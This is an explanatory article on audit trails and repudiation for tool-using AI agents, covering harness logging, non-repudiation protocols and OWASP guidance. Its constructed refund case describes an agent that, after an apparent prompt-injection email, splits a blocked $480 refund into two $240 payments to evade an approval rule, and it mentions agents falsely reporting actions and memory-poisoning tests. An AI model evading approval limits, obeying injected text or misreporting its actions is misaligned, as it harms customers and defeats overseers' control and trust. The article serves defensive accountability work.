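# Audit trails for AI agents: what to record, and why repudiation is met with logging rather than attack tests

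## Agents, tool calls and the records they leave

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. A tool is any function that the surrounding software lets the model use, such as querying a database, making a payment, editing a file or sending an email. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a trade-press guide for heads of information security, cites a Google Cloud survey of 3,466 senior business leaders in which more than half had deployed agents and 39% had more than ten in production.

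An agent can pay out money or delete files while no one is watching. Later, a customer may deny having asked for the payment, or a manager may deny having approved it. Security engineers call it repudiation when someone denies an action, or responsibility for it, and others cannot prove otherwise. The usual defence is an audit trail, a protected, ordered set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what, when and with what permission. Whether anyone can build such a trail depends on what passes between the model, the software around it and the tools, and on who can record it.

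### One tool call, step by step

A language model only produces output, so other software has to act on it. This software, called the harness, runs the model's tool calls, returns the results and usually writes the record. The operator (called the deployer in EU law) is the organisation that deploys the agent and gives it access.

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle customer mail, and a customer asks where her parcel is. The harness first sends a request to the model provider, the company that hosts the model. The request contains the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a description of each available tool, including its name, purpose and arguments. The tools' code stays with the shop.

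The model's reply then contains a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here an order lookup) and supplies the arguments (here the order number). Nothing has run yet. *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The provider and the harness can both already make a record, since the provider has the incoming request and the model's reply on its servers, and the harness has the reply as soon as it arrives.

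Next the harness checks the call and runs it. It may check that the arguments are well formed, that the shop's rules permit the action, or that a person has approved it. Only the harness is well placed to record both the call and the decision to allow or refuse it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts its recording code between the request and its execution, which requires no change to the model. The code logs the arguments, the approval that authorised the call and the time.

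*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working layer of this kind called Aegis. It allows a call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer, and records each decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. The researchers were testing their own system, but the difference is large enough that delay seems a weak reason not to keep records.

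The tool that answers the call may belong to the shop or to another company, such as a carrier or a payment processor. Whoever runs it can log the request, the credential that came with it and what the system did in response. Many tools now connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for calling tools and returning results. Red Hat's *mcp security logging and runtime security measures* advises those who run these tool servers to log every request and tool call, with the time and the user or access token behind it. Practice seems to fall well short of that. According to the security firm Bishop Fox, the protocol leaves logging to whoever builds the server, and most servers record either nothing or only a tool name and a timestamp. Both companies sell into this market, so they may somewhat overstate the urgency.

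Finally, the harness returns the result to the model by sending the provider a new request that contains the earlier messages, the tool call and the result. This repeats until the model replies with a final text instead of another tool call. Because each request includes the earlier messages, the provider ends up with a nearly full transcript. But it has the tool results only as the harness reported them, so if a faulty harness reported a lookup that never ran, the provider's copy would contain that false result too.

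For some tools, the provider has the first-hand record of each call and the harness has only the provider's report of it. Anthropic, for example, runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers, and a single request from the operator can trigger several searches before a reply comes back.

A fourth possible source of records is a network gateway, a machine through which an organisation routes its outgoing traffic. It can log each connection to the model provider or an outside tool, and can store the contents if the organisation has set it up to decrypt them.

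| Who can write a record | What it can record at first hand | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's full input and its replies; tools that run on the provider's servers | Whether a tool on the operator's side ran at all |
| Harness | Tool calls, rule checks, approvals, results received | What the tool's own systems did behind the answer |
| Tool provider | Requests that arrived, the credential used, the effect | The conversation, and any call the harness blocked |
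| Network gateway | Time, destination and perhaps content of outside traffic | Checks and approvals inside the harness |

The harness can write the fullest record, but an investigator may also need to check the harness itself. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves a record that omits both the reply and the rejection. Every line in that record is accurate, and the researchers noticed the omission only because they kept a second record outside the harness.

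### Logs, traces, monitoring and audit trails

Engineers use the word "log" loosely for several things that differ in purpose and in reader.

Developers write debugging logs to find out why their own code failed. They use whatever format suits them and delete logs that get in the way. A line such as "refund rejected, retrying" may be all they need, but an outsider who reads it a year later cannot tell which refund it refers to, who gave the instruction or which rule applied.

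A performance trace follows one request through a system as a series of timed steps, called spans, so that engineers can find what is slow or broken. The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes shared formats for traces. Its format for tool calls, still marked as in development, appears in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which lists the tool's name and an identifier for the call as recommended fields. The trace includes the arguments and the result only if the operator opts in, because they may contain sensitive information. By default, it also omits the model's instructions, inputs and outputs. The format has no tool-call field for a permission or an approval. This design is sensible for finding a slow database, but the default trace omits the amount and destination that someone investigating a payment would need.

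Operators of busy systems also deliberately discard most of their traces. According to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, a sample of 1% or less can represent the rest very accurately, which is true for measuring speed. But a dispute concerns one particular run, and a 1% random sample has only a 1% chance of including its trace. Some samplers select traces after a run has finished, keeping those with errors or long delays. This does little to preserve the trace of a wrongful payment that went through quickly and without error. The guide lists regulation that forbids dropping data as a reason not to sample.

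Monitoring is the live, mostly automated review of records as they come in. In *C9*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, distinguishes monitoring from security logging, which means recording security information while an application runs. Monitoring alerts go to the person on duty, who wants to stop something within minutes. Monitoring can work well and still leave little record for anyone who needs to review what happened later.

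The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an audit trail as a chronological record of system activity "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of events from start to result. A record must therefore be judged by what a later reader needs from it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds two conditions. The record should be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to it can be detected, though not prevented, and it should link technical events to the approvals behind them. The paper gives the example of a bank whose chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has plenty of records, but they are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, so nobody can easily work out which version was live and who approved it. The proposed audit trail covers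 a model's training, release and later monitoring. An agent's individual tool calls need a more detailed record of the same kind.

Making a record tamper-evident relies mainly on two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and nobody can in practice construct different data with the same hash. A digital signature is a value computed from data with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that data.

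### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is a property of a system that produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. An operator can commission an audit of a system that is not auditable, but the auditors will not have enough evidence to reach an answer.

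The researchers also distinguish auditability from observability, the engineers' term for being able to follow a system's state from the outside through traces and dashboards. A dashboard can list every prompt and tool name but omit who approved a call, or offer no assurance that the entries are unaltered. The researchers argue that auditability would still be needed with better-behaved models, because many failures come from changing tools, outside services and human approvals. If a system is poorly instrumented, a well-behaved model leaves no better evidence than a badly behaved one.

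Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, since they define accountability as something an auditor establishes from evidence. Ojewale and colleagues use the word more broadly, to mean that identifiable people can be questioned and can face consequences. A shop might be accountable in that sense, and have to repay a customer under its own terms of sale, even if nobody ever finds out what its agent did. But without evidence the shop could not show that the fault lay elsewhere, and most disputes over an agent's actions are likely to depend on where the fault lay.

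### A disputed refund

The following case is constructed. No real shop or customer stands behind it, though each part of it is ordinary.

A shop uses an agent, built on a software vendor's product, to handle customer mail and issue refunds. The agent works under a shared service account, a login that belongs to no single person and that several of the shop's programs and employees use. The shop requires a person to approve any refund over $300.

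An email in a customer's name asks for a $480 refund to a card number that is not the one the shop has on file. The agent calls the refund tool for $480, but the harness blocks the call and returns a message that refunds over $300 need approval. The agent then calls the tool twice more for $240 each, using the card number from the email. Both payments go through because each is under the limit.

When the refund is discovered, everyone denies responsibility. The customer denies asking for money to be sent to that card. The shop says that nobody there approved the refund and that its rule was meant to prevent this. The vendor says its software applied the shop's rule correctly all three times.

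The email may have been a prompt injection, which is text in an email, web page or tool result that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. The shop could have looked for that weakness with an attack test, also called red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave before an attacker does. Such a test might have shown that the agent will split a refund to get under the limit, but it could not show who sent this email or what the agent did with it. To settle the dispute, the shop has to use its records to answer four questions.

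- What happened? The payment company's log would contain two successful refunds of $240 and no sign of the $480 attempt, which never left the shop. Nian and colleagues describe a close parallel, an agent whose email a policy check blocks and which then sends a modified version. An auditor who has only the final action cannot tell a clean run from a way round the rule.
- Was it allowed? Each payment complies with the rule if the limit applies to single refunds. If the shop meant the limit to cover everything paid on one order, the pair breaks it. And the rule as it stands has nothing in it about where the money may go.
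- Who answers for it? The service account identifies no person, and the email proves only that someone wrote in the customer's name. Even a perfect reconstruction would leave part of this open, because tracing a failure to a technical cause is a separate matter from allocating legal or organisational responsibility, as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cautions.
- Can the record be believed? The vendor wrote the harness that made the record, and the shop has had it in its keeping ever since. Both are parties to the dispute, and the customer has no copy.

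## What repudiation means when software acts for people

Software engineers usually meet repudiation as the R in STRIDE, Microsoft's list of six types of threat. Each type violates a property that a secure system should have. A team designing a system works out how each type could arise in each part of it. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, considers the list a good starting point for agents but too narrow on its own, because it does not cover their unpredictable decisions or the ways several agents interact.

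| Threat type | Property it violates | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger writes to the shop in a customer's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | An employee alters the card number in a stored refund request |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer who did ask for a refund denies it, and the shop cannot show otherwise |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The agent emails one customer's address to another |
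| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of emails stops the agent from answering anyone |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | An employee with read-only access finds a way to issue refunds |

Microsoft's *Repudiation*, a reference page for engineers, defines the threat as someone taking an action but claiming otherwise, with or without malicious intent. This includes a clerk who denies deleting a database record because they forgot, as well as one who lies about it. Crawley (2024), in *Threat Modeling Gameplay with EoP*, a manual for a card game about finding threats, emphasizes the evidence. On one card, an attacker can say "I didn't do that" and nobody can prove otherwise, because the audit trail entries do not identify users. That weakness exists from the day the system goes live, even if nobody ever denies an action.

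Microsoft's wording also assumes that the person took the action and the denial is false. Whoever has to settle a dispute does not know at the start whether that is true, which is one reason people confuse repudiation with spoofing. The customer is repudiating the refund email if she wrote it herself, but if a stranger wrote it in her name, the stranger spoofed her and her denial is true. In both cases, the shop sees an email in her name and a customer who says she never sent it.

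Tampering with records is different from repudiation. Someone at the shop might delete the blocked $480 attempt from the harness's log, destroying evidence that could have answered a denial. If that person then denies having touched the log, that denial is also repudiation, and Microsoft gives it as an example. Even an unaltered log may not be enough to answer a denial, for instance when the only name in it is a shared account's.

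Non-repudiation is not always desirable. Huang notes that LINDDUN, a method for finding privacy threats, lists non-repudiation as a threat. For example, an employee who reports misconduct may need to be able to deny it later. In a dissertation on cryptography and evidence, Roe calls this opposite goal "plausible deniability" and observes that properties that make a protocol defective for one goal can be benefits for the other.

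### Proof of origin and proof of receipt

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) explains that a non-repudiation service provides evidence against a denial but does not prevent it. No technology can stop people from making denials, despite what the word "non-repudiation" suggests. The international standard *Information security — Non-repudiation* (ISO/IEC, 2020) sets the goal of producing, keeping and verifying evidence about a claimed event, so that people can resolve disputes about its "occurrence or non-occurrence". The evidence should therefore support true denials as well as refute false ones. The standard leaves it to others to arbitrate disputes.

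There are two basic kinds of evidence for a message. Proof of origin protects the recipient if the sender denies sending it, and proof of receipt protects the sender if the recipient denies receiving it. Each side therefore needs to hold evidence that the other helped to create. Zhou and Gollmann stress in *Evidence and non-repudiation* (1997) that resolving a dispute depends on the evidence the participants hold.

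Exchanging this evidence fairly is harder than it sounds. Suppose Alice sends Bob a signed order and wants a signed receipt. If she sends the order first, Bob can read it and then decide not to sign. If Bob has to sign first, he is acknowledging something he has not seen. Zhou and Gollmann worked on this problem in *Observations on non-repudiation* (1996) and related papers. In outline, their solution has four steps:

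1. Alice encrypts the order and sends it to Bob with her signature, but keeps the key.
2. Bob, who cannot yet read the order, signs a receipt for the encrypted version.
3. Alice gives the key to a third party that both of them trust.
4. The third party makes the key available to both, with its own signature as confirmation.

At the end, Alice can prove that Bob had everything he needed to read the order, and Bob can prove that the order came from Alice. If either stops early, neither gains an advantage. *Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (Zhou and Gollmann, 1997) describes a variant that involves the third party only when one side fails to get its evidence.

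An ordinary tool call usually involves no such exchange. Unless the shop and the payment company sign their messages to each other, neither side's log proves much against the other, although the logs can corroborate each other if they agree.

Agents also separate steps that the older model could treat as one, such as approving a message and sending it. *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* (McCullagh and Caelli, 2000) quotes a draft ISO guideline that divides proof of origin into proof of who approved a message's content and proof of who sent it. The guideline also divides proof of delivery into proof that the recipient received the message and proof that the recipient recognised its content. A person who writes and sends a letter has normally approved its content. The shop's harness sent two refund requests whose content perhaps no person had approved.

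### What a signature proves

McCullagh, a lawyer, and Caelli, a computer scientist, quoted the guideline to object to how engineers used the term. Under common law, people can always contest a signature attributed to them by claiming that it is a forgery, or that they signed only because of fraud, undue influence or unconscionable conduct. If they claim forgery, the party relying on the signature has to prove that it is genuine. But engineers used "non-repudiation" to mean authentication that nobody could later refute. In a legal dispute, that meaning would move the burden of proof to the owner of the key or remove the right to contest the signature.

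The technical part of McCullagh and Caelli's objection is that verifying a digital signature afterwards shows only that someone or something used the private key, not that its owner signed. A malicious program could copy the key from the owner's computer without any visible trace, and she would then struggle to prove that she had not signed. For paper signatures, a witness who is present at the signing is a partial remedy. For digital signatures, McCullagh and Caelli proposed that people sign only on trusted systems, whose security independent evaluators have checked.

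Their paper started an argument on cryptography mailing lists. Reinhold (2000) concluded that known cryptography could not provide non-repudiation unless the law made people protect their keys or accept the consequences, which he thought unacceptable. Ed Gerck, who helped write internet standards for digital certificates, defended the concept as useful. The disagreement was still going in 2012, when *the myth of non repudiation*, an article on the Canadian legal site Slaw, attributed the term to engineers and to the marketing staff of companies that sell electronic signatures.

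Agents make the objection stronger. In 2000, a program that used a key without its owner's knowledge was malware. An agent's harness holds a credential so that it can act when nobody is watching, which makes using a key without its owner's knowledge part of the normal design. A trusted signing system would not solve this either. In the refund case, the failure was in the model's response to an email. Nobody needed to steal a key, and a harness on a perfectly secure machine would have sent the same two payments.

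Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish key-holder non-repudiation from intent non-repudiation. Engineers can reliably prove that the holder of a key produced a signature, but not yet that a person understood and intended a particular tool call, because the model's probabilistic reasoning comes between the task the person approved and the call, and leaves no cryptographic record. The researchers argue that either a person must approve each consequential action or someone must prove with formal methods that the action falls within the original instruction, and that more cryptography will not help.

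For some purposes, though, the key may be enough. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes assigning responsibility by who holds the key and who delegated the authority. Agents would act through entities called A-corps, which would sign everything they do. An outsider could then check that a wire transfer was authorised without deciding whether the same agent had persisted from one moment to the next. This is compatible with McCullagh and Caelli's technical point, because a rule about who answers for a key does not depend on what the key's owner intended. Such a rule would probably make the shop answerable for the two refunds, but it would not establish whether the customer had asked for them.

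A similar rule already existed when McCullagh and Caelli wrote. Article 13 of the United Nations model law on electronic commerce, which they reproduce, treats a message as a party's own if it came from a system that the party, or someone acting for it, had programmed to run automatically. McCullagh and Caelli opposed the article because, on their reading, it also put the burden of proving a forgery on the alleged signer. But its provision on automatic systems would make it hard for an operator to disown an agent's message just because no person had written it.

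### OWASP's broader threat

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists 17 threats specific to agents. The eighth, T8, is "Repudiation & Untraceability", which arises when people cannot trace or account for an agent's actions because of insufficient logging or opaque decision-making. A longer description in the guide adds that this makes it hard to audit decisions, assign accountability or detect malicious activity. Neither description requires anyone to deny an action. Some of the guide's examples involve an attacker who exploits weak logging, but in one the logging simply fails and a company cannot show whether its agent followed the rules.

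Widening the idea of repudiation is reasonable for agents, because the people involved may not know what happened. The shop's staff did not choose to split the refund and may not know that the agent did. If the harness kept no log of the agent's tool calls, the shop could be unable to explain the payments even if everyone told the truth.

Still, T8 seems to combine two threats. *Right to History* (2026) distinguishes between knowing what an agent did and being able to prove it to third parties. Without a log, a shop does not know what its agent did. If it keeps a complete log that its own staff can edit, it may know exactly what happened, but the customer has little reason to believe the shop's account. *Mandato* (2026) calls ordinary application logs nearly worthless in a dispute because they are unsigned, incomplete and open to alteration. That is probably too strong, since an investigator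 can check even an editable log against the payment company's records. Both papers also propose their own systems to address these problems.

If nobody can trace an action to anyone, everyone involved can deny it. A party that controls the only record can also deny an action it knows took place. More logging therefore makes actions easier to trace, but it defeats a false denial only if other people can rely on the log. It is clearer to treat untraceability and false denial as separate threats that share part of their remedy. T8 also covers a third problem, opaque decision-making. The shop might prove that its agent paid $240 twice and still not know why the model split the amount.

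*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) offers a much stricter definition of what it calls agent nonrepudiation. For every action within a chosen set, the record must contain an entry that binds together:

- the identity of the agent that acted
- the inputs and outputs observed at the time
- the action's position in the sequence.

If any party, including the agent or its operator, denies or alters any of these, a verifier must reject the record and locate the changed entry. If the shop's record met this definition and covered blocked calls, the shop could not deny that the $480 attempt came before the two payments of $240. But the definition does not cover permission, so a record could meet it without identifying anyone who had authorised the refund.

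### Who can deny what

In the refund case at least four kinds of party have something to deny, and different evidence would answer each of them.

The user, here the customer, may deny having sent the instruction. Or she may admit asking for a refund but deny asking for it to go to a new card. Proof of origin would answer only the first denial. For the second, someone has to compare her request with what the agent did. Surapani and colleagues argue that authority should start with the human user and never grow as it passes through the operator and the agent to the tool.

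The operator can hardly deny that the payments took place, because the payment company has its own log. The shop could more easily deny the blocked $480 attempt, because it holds the harness's log. The operator can also deny that anyone approved the payments, or claim that the agent exceeded its instructions. *Mandato* bases its design on the civil-law contract of mandate, under which an agent acts in the name and on behalf of a principal. Lawyers already know how to deal with the scope of a mandate and with a principal who ratifies an act afterwards.

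The software vendor may deny that its harness misapplied a rule, and the company that hosts the model may deny that the model produced a particular tool call. Running the model again would not settle the dispute, because its output can vary between runs. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns much of the responsibility to the coordinating software around the model, roughly the harness, which determines whether and how to carry out the model's reply, however inappropriate that reply is. The paper leaves the end user with the final responsibility for using the service at all. This allocation does little to settle the refund case, because the vendor wrote the harness and the shop set its rules, so each can still blame the other.

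The tool provider may deny receiving a request, or claim it was for a different amount. This is closest to the situation Zhou and Gollmann studied. The shop needs proof of receipt from the payment company, and the payment company needs proof that the request came from the shop.

Some writers, such as Huang, also include the agent, describing repudiation as "AI agents denying actions they performed". After the second payment, for example, the shop's agent might falsely tell the staff that it had issued no refund. But an agent is not a legal person, so it has no liability to escape by denying an action. Its report is model output, which may be false through error or deception, and OWASP lists deceptive behaviour as a separate threat, T7. If the shop repeats the false report to the customer, even in good faith, the shop is denying the refund.

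An agent's explanation of who told it to act is weak evidence, even when nothing suggests deception. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that had designated owners but also dealt with other people, concludes that an agent cannot reliably determine on whose behalf someone is acting. An investigator therefore has to compare the agent's account with records the model did not write.

### Hard cases

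Suppose an employee of the shop logs in under her own name and asks the agent to deal with the morning's mail. One email contains a prompt injection, and the agent sends $240 to a stranger. The employee truthfully denies ordering the payment, but her login started the run and the agent's credentials were valid. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as untrusted content borrowing the authority of the human user. *Agents of Chaos* explains that models are vulnerable to this because they process both instructions and data as tokens (small units of text), with no fundamental difference between them.

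Because the employee did not take the action, her denial is not repudiation under Microsoft's definition, but it is repudiation in the legal sense, and she is right to make it. A log that recorded only her login would count against her, so a system that only made it harder for users to deny things would treat her unfairly. The evidence has to be able to show that the instruction came from the email. The shop might reply that she accepted the risk when she gave the agent her mail to handle, but proof of where the instruction came from would not settle whether she is responsible.

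Shared accounts raise a different problem. Microsoft counts using someone else's account to avoid getting caught as an example of repudiation. At the shop, nobody needs to borrow an account because the agent's is already shared. The payment company's log would disprove a claim by the shop that its account made no payments. But it would not show which employee or program behind the account made them, so any one employee could still deny responsibility. A log is therefore non-repudiable only against a particular party and for a particular action.

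Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for cases where a system accepts a valid credential but nobody can connect the call to a task that a person authorised. They consider such a call more dangerous than one with no valid credential, because it looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

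Finally, suppose the harness had sent the $480 refund to a manager, who approved it along with fifty others without reading any of them. She could not truthfully deny approving it, but she could truthfully deny knowing that the card number was not the one on file. The draft ISO guideline's distinction between receiving a message and recognising its content applies here, because the log of her click proves only that the request reached her and that she responded.

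Her ignorance may not protect her, because the English courts have generally held people to documents they signed without reading, as in *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934). But an approval given in ignorance is poor evidence that anyone intended the payment, and getting that evidence was the reason for involving a person. OWASP treats the overloading of human reviewers as a separate threat, T10, which better evidence of her approval would not remove. Recording what was on her screen as well could show that the card number was there for her to read, but not that she read it.

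## Why repudiation is met with records and other threats with attack tests

Security teams look for most weaknesses in an agent by attacking it. They send it malicious emails, try to talk it out of its rules, and call its tools with arguments that it should refuse. But they mostly counter repudiation by keeping records, because of when a denial comes, what can answer it, and how many actions it might concern.

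### A denial has no input to test

*AI security testing*, an online guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, describes how to test for prompt injection. Testers collect known attacks and adapt them to the system. For the shop, they might write emails asking for money to go to a new card. They pair each attack with a way of detecting success, such as searching the output for a customer's phone number or checking for a payment that should not have gone out. They send the attacks through the same route and filters as real mail, and repeat them because a model's behaviour varies between runs. Then they judge how serious each successful attack is, and test again after the developers fix the problem.

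This procedure needs an input that the tester can choose and a failure that the tester can see soon afterwards, and a denial provides neither. Suppose a customer emails to ask for a refund, receives it, and three months later denies having asked. The agent read a genuine request and paid the right amount to the right card, so a tester who had watched every step would have found nothing to report. The run causes trouble only because she later denies the request and the shop lacks evidence that she made it. No output of the agent would have revealed that the evidence was missing.

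A tester could pose as the customer and deny that a refund took place, to see how the staff cope. This would be useful, but the result would depend on what the staff found in the log.

Attack tests also measure how often an agent misbehaves, but settling a dispute requires knowing what it did in a particular case. If the shop's agent split a blocked refund in 30 of 100 test runs, the shop should probably take it out of service. But in the dispute over the $480, that result would only make one account of events more plausible.

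### Missing evidence cannot be added later

When testers find that an agent follows instructions in emails, the shop can change the agent and repeat the test, and the change protects every later customer. Fixing a log helps only with actions taken after the fix. If the shop discovers in June that its harness never recorded card numbers, it cannot get May's numbers from the harness's log.

Nian and colleagues state this limit generally. Someone who reconstructs events afterwards must work with the surviving record, and cannot add fields that nobody captured or protections that the record lacked at the time. Investigators can sometimes recover part of what is missing, for example from another company's log, but they cannot count on it.

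The researchers also prove a small result about rules that a program can check, such as the shop's $300 rule. Checking a record against such a rule can show that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide. If the rule depends on a field that is missing from every entry that could have supplied it, the record is always insufficient, however many events the log contains.

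If the shop meant its limit to cover the total refunded on an order, an auditor needs the amount and order number of each refund to check whether the limit was kept. If the harness logged amounts without order numbers, nobody could tell from the log whether the two $240 refunds belonged to one order or two, and more entries of the same kind would not help.

The shop therefore has to decide what to record before it knows which action anyone will dispute. This is a reason to record widely, though storage and privacy limit how much it can keep.

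### Sampling and coverage

A test can only try some of the things an agent might do. How much a clean result proves is a matter of arithmetic.

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 trials in which the agent handles a refund email, and the agent never misbehaves. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the shop can rule out any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.003, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The rule of three approximates this upper bound as 3/n after n trials without a failure.

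If the agent then performs 200,000 actions, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean about 600 failures, but the clean test is also compatible with none. To lower the bound to one expected failure in 200,000 actions, the shop would need about 600,000 clean trials, three times the number of actions.

Even this bound holds only if the trials resemble real use. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to use the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as the live system, so a bound from last month's tests may not hold after a model update. It also warns that an attack that fails in the first message of a conversation may succeed by the tenth, which a test using only single emails would miss.

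The bound doesn't hold against attackers, because they choose their emails. If one wording always works and none of the 1,000 trials contained it, an attacker who finds it will succeed every time. And if a wording works only 0.3% of the time, an attacker who sends it 1,000 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This is why OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to report rates instead of a single pass or fail, to assume that attackers know the test inputs, and not to dismiss a severe outcome just because it is rare.

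Skilled testers look for the worst case instead of sampling at random, so a thousand of their failed attacks are better evidence than a thousand ordinary emails. But no formula converts that evidence into a failure rate.

A log can cover every action, because each tool call passes through the harness anyway, but its completeness matters a great deal. A log that misses 2% of the same 200,000 actions leaves 4,000 with no evidence. Most of those would be harmless actions that nobody will ever dispute, so the 4,000 can't be compared directly with the 600 actions that went wrong. If the gaps fell at random, they would include about 12 of the 600, and the log would hold evidence about the other 588.

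Gaps in logs are often not random. In the SWE-agent case, the harness omitted exactly the replies it had rejected. If the shop's harness recorded only successful calls, every blocked refund would be missing, including the $480 attempt, but the log might still contain 98% of all calls. A coverage percentage is therefore of little use unless the reader also knows what kind of action is missing.

The arithmetic applies to the model, whose behaviour varies, and much less to the ordinary code around it. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing the checks on tool calls separately, by sending made-up calls straight to the layer that enforces them. The shop's $300 rule is probably a few lines of code that give the same result every time, so a handful of tests would be enough. A test with two $240 refunds on the same order would have exposed the gap in the rule before the shop lost any money, whereas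 a log could only have explained the loss afterwards.

### How OWASP and Promptfoo divide the work

In its table of 17 threats to agents, OWASP recommends red teaming for three: T7, misaligned and deceptive behaviour; T13, rogue agents in multi-agent systems; and T17, compromise of the components an agent is built from. For T8, repudiation and untraceability, it recommends comprehensive logging, cryptographic verification, richer metadata and real-time monitoring, with logs that are signed and unchangeable. Under a later checklist, operators should also log each time a person overrides the agent's recommendation, and flag risky actions that a reviewer first refuses and someone later approves in suspicious circumstances.

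Repudiation (T8) is the only threat for which every measure OWASP recommends involves keeping records or monitoring them. For each of the others, OWASP includes at least one measure that blocks or limits the harmful action, such as an access check, a quota or a sandbox. T8's row also omits red teaming, but that means little by itself, because 13 other rows omit it too. They include tool misuse (T2) and the manipulation of an agent's goals (T6), and testers routinely use attacks to test for both.

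The split is sharper in a shorter list of the ten most critical risks for agents, which OWASP (2025) compiled with more than 100 contributors. Promptfoo is a tool for automated attack tests, and its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* gives a test recipe for each of the ten. A recipe combines generators of hostile inputs with ways of delivering them, such as a conversation that grows more insistent with each turn. For memory poisoning, the inputs are designed to plant false information that the agent will use later and to make details from one user's session leak into another's.

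The ten risks include goal hijacking, tool misuse, cascading failures and rogue agents. None is called repudiation or untraceability, and none of the input generators in Promptfoo's recipes is named after logs or audit trails.

OWASP kept T8 in version 1.1 of its longer guide, published the same month. There, T8 still has its own description and mitigations and appears in all three worked examples: an office assistant, a home security system and an expense-claims process. OWASP may have left T8 out of the shorter list's headings because untraceable actions usually make some other harm harder to resolve, while the list focuses on how attackers cause harm.

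The omission can still matter in practice. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, points customers to the ten risks as a structure for their red-team scenarios. A company that based all its tests on those risks could do well in every test and still have a log that would be useless in a dispute.

### Logging prevents nothing by itself

A complete log of the refund would not have stopped either payment. Any protection from logging has to come through deterrence, detection or recovery, which are not equally reliable.

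A log deters people who know that it records their actions under their own names. A shop employee tempted to send a friend a refund may decide not to. But a log does little to deter a stranger who sends an injection from a throwaway address, and the shop has no good reason to expect it to restrain the model, which faces no penalty.

Detection is more promising for agents, because software can read the log as the harness writes it. OWASP advises operators to look for chains of tool calls that bypass a policy and for agents that call the same tool repeatedly in an unusually short time. The split refund fits both descriptions, and a monitor with access to the harness's log could have held the second payment for a person to check.

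Recovery is everything the shop does once it knows. With a good log, staff can find the card that received the money, look for other refunds to it, and ask the payment company to reverse the payments. The log doesn't guarantee that the money comes back, and after a few weeks it probably won't. In OWASP's example of an office assistant that an attacker has taken over through an email, the company needs a log of what the assistant did both to notice the attack and to investigate it afterwards.

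An operator that needs to stop wrongful payments should rely on access checks, spending limits and human approval, and test them. None of these controls can stop a customer from falsely denying that she requested a payment, but a record can refute her denial.

### Records and tests depend on each other

OWASP recommends logging for tool misuse (T2) and for abuse of the protocols that agents use to communicate (T16), as well as for repudiation. For tool misuse, it recommends logging tool calls to help spot anomalies and review incidents afterward. For memory poisoning (T1), it recommends snapshots of the agent's memory that an investigator can examine and restore.

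Imagining the shop without logs helps show for which threats logging is the main defence. The shop could still limit tool misuse by restricting which tools the agent can call and how often, but it could answer a false denial only with whatever other companies had happened to record.

Attack tests also depend on records. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source tool for attacking AI models, can show whether an agent's model resists malicious instructions and deceptive framing. To validate the whole system, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, testers also need data from the agent's framework, its tools and the cloud environment it runs in.

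Suppose a tester sends the shop's agent a hostile email, and the agent replies that it cannot help. The test could appear to pass even if the agent called the refund tool before it wrote the reply. Only a record from the harness or the payment company would show that call. OWASP AI Exchange similarly describes checking downstream systems for effects as more effective than scanning the model's output for signs of them.

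### Testing the audit trail itself

Although no input triggers a denial, some inputs can damage a log. In two of OWASP's three T8 scenarios, an attacker does this on purpose. In one, the attacker makes a financial system's records incomplete, and in the other, the attacker gets a security agent to act while leaving little trace. Testers can look for such weaknesses before an attacker does.

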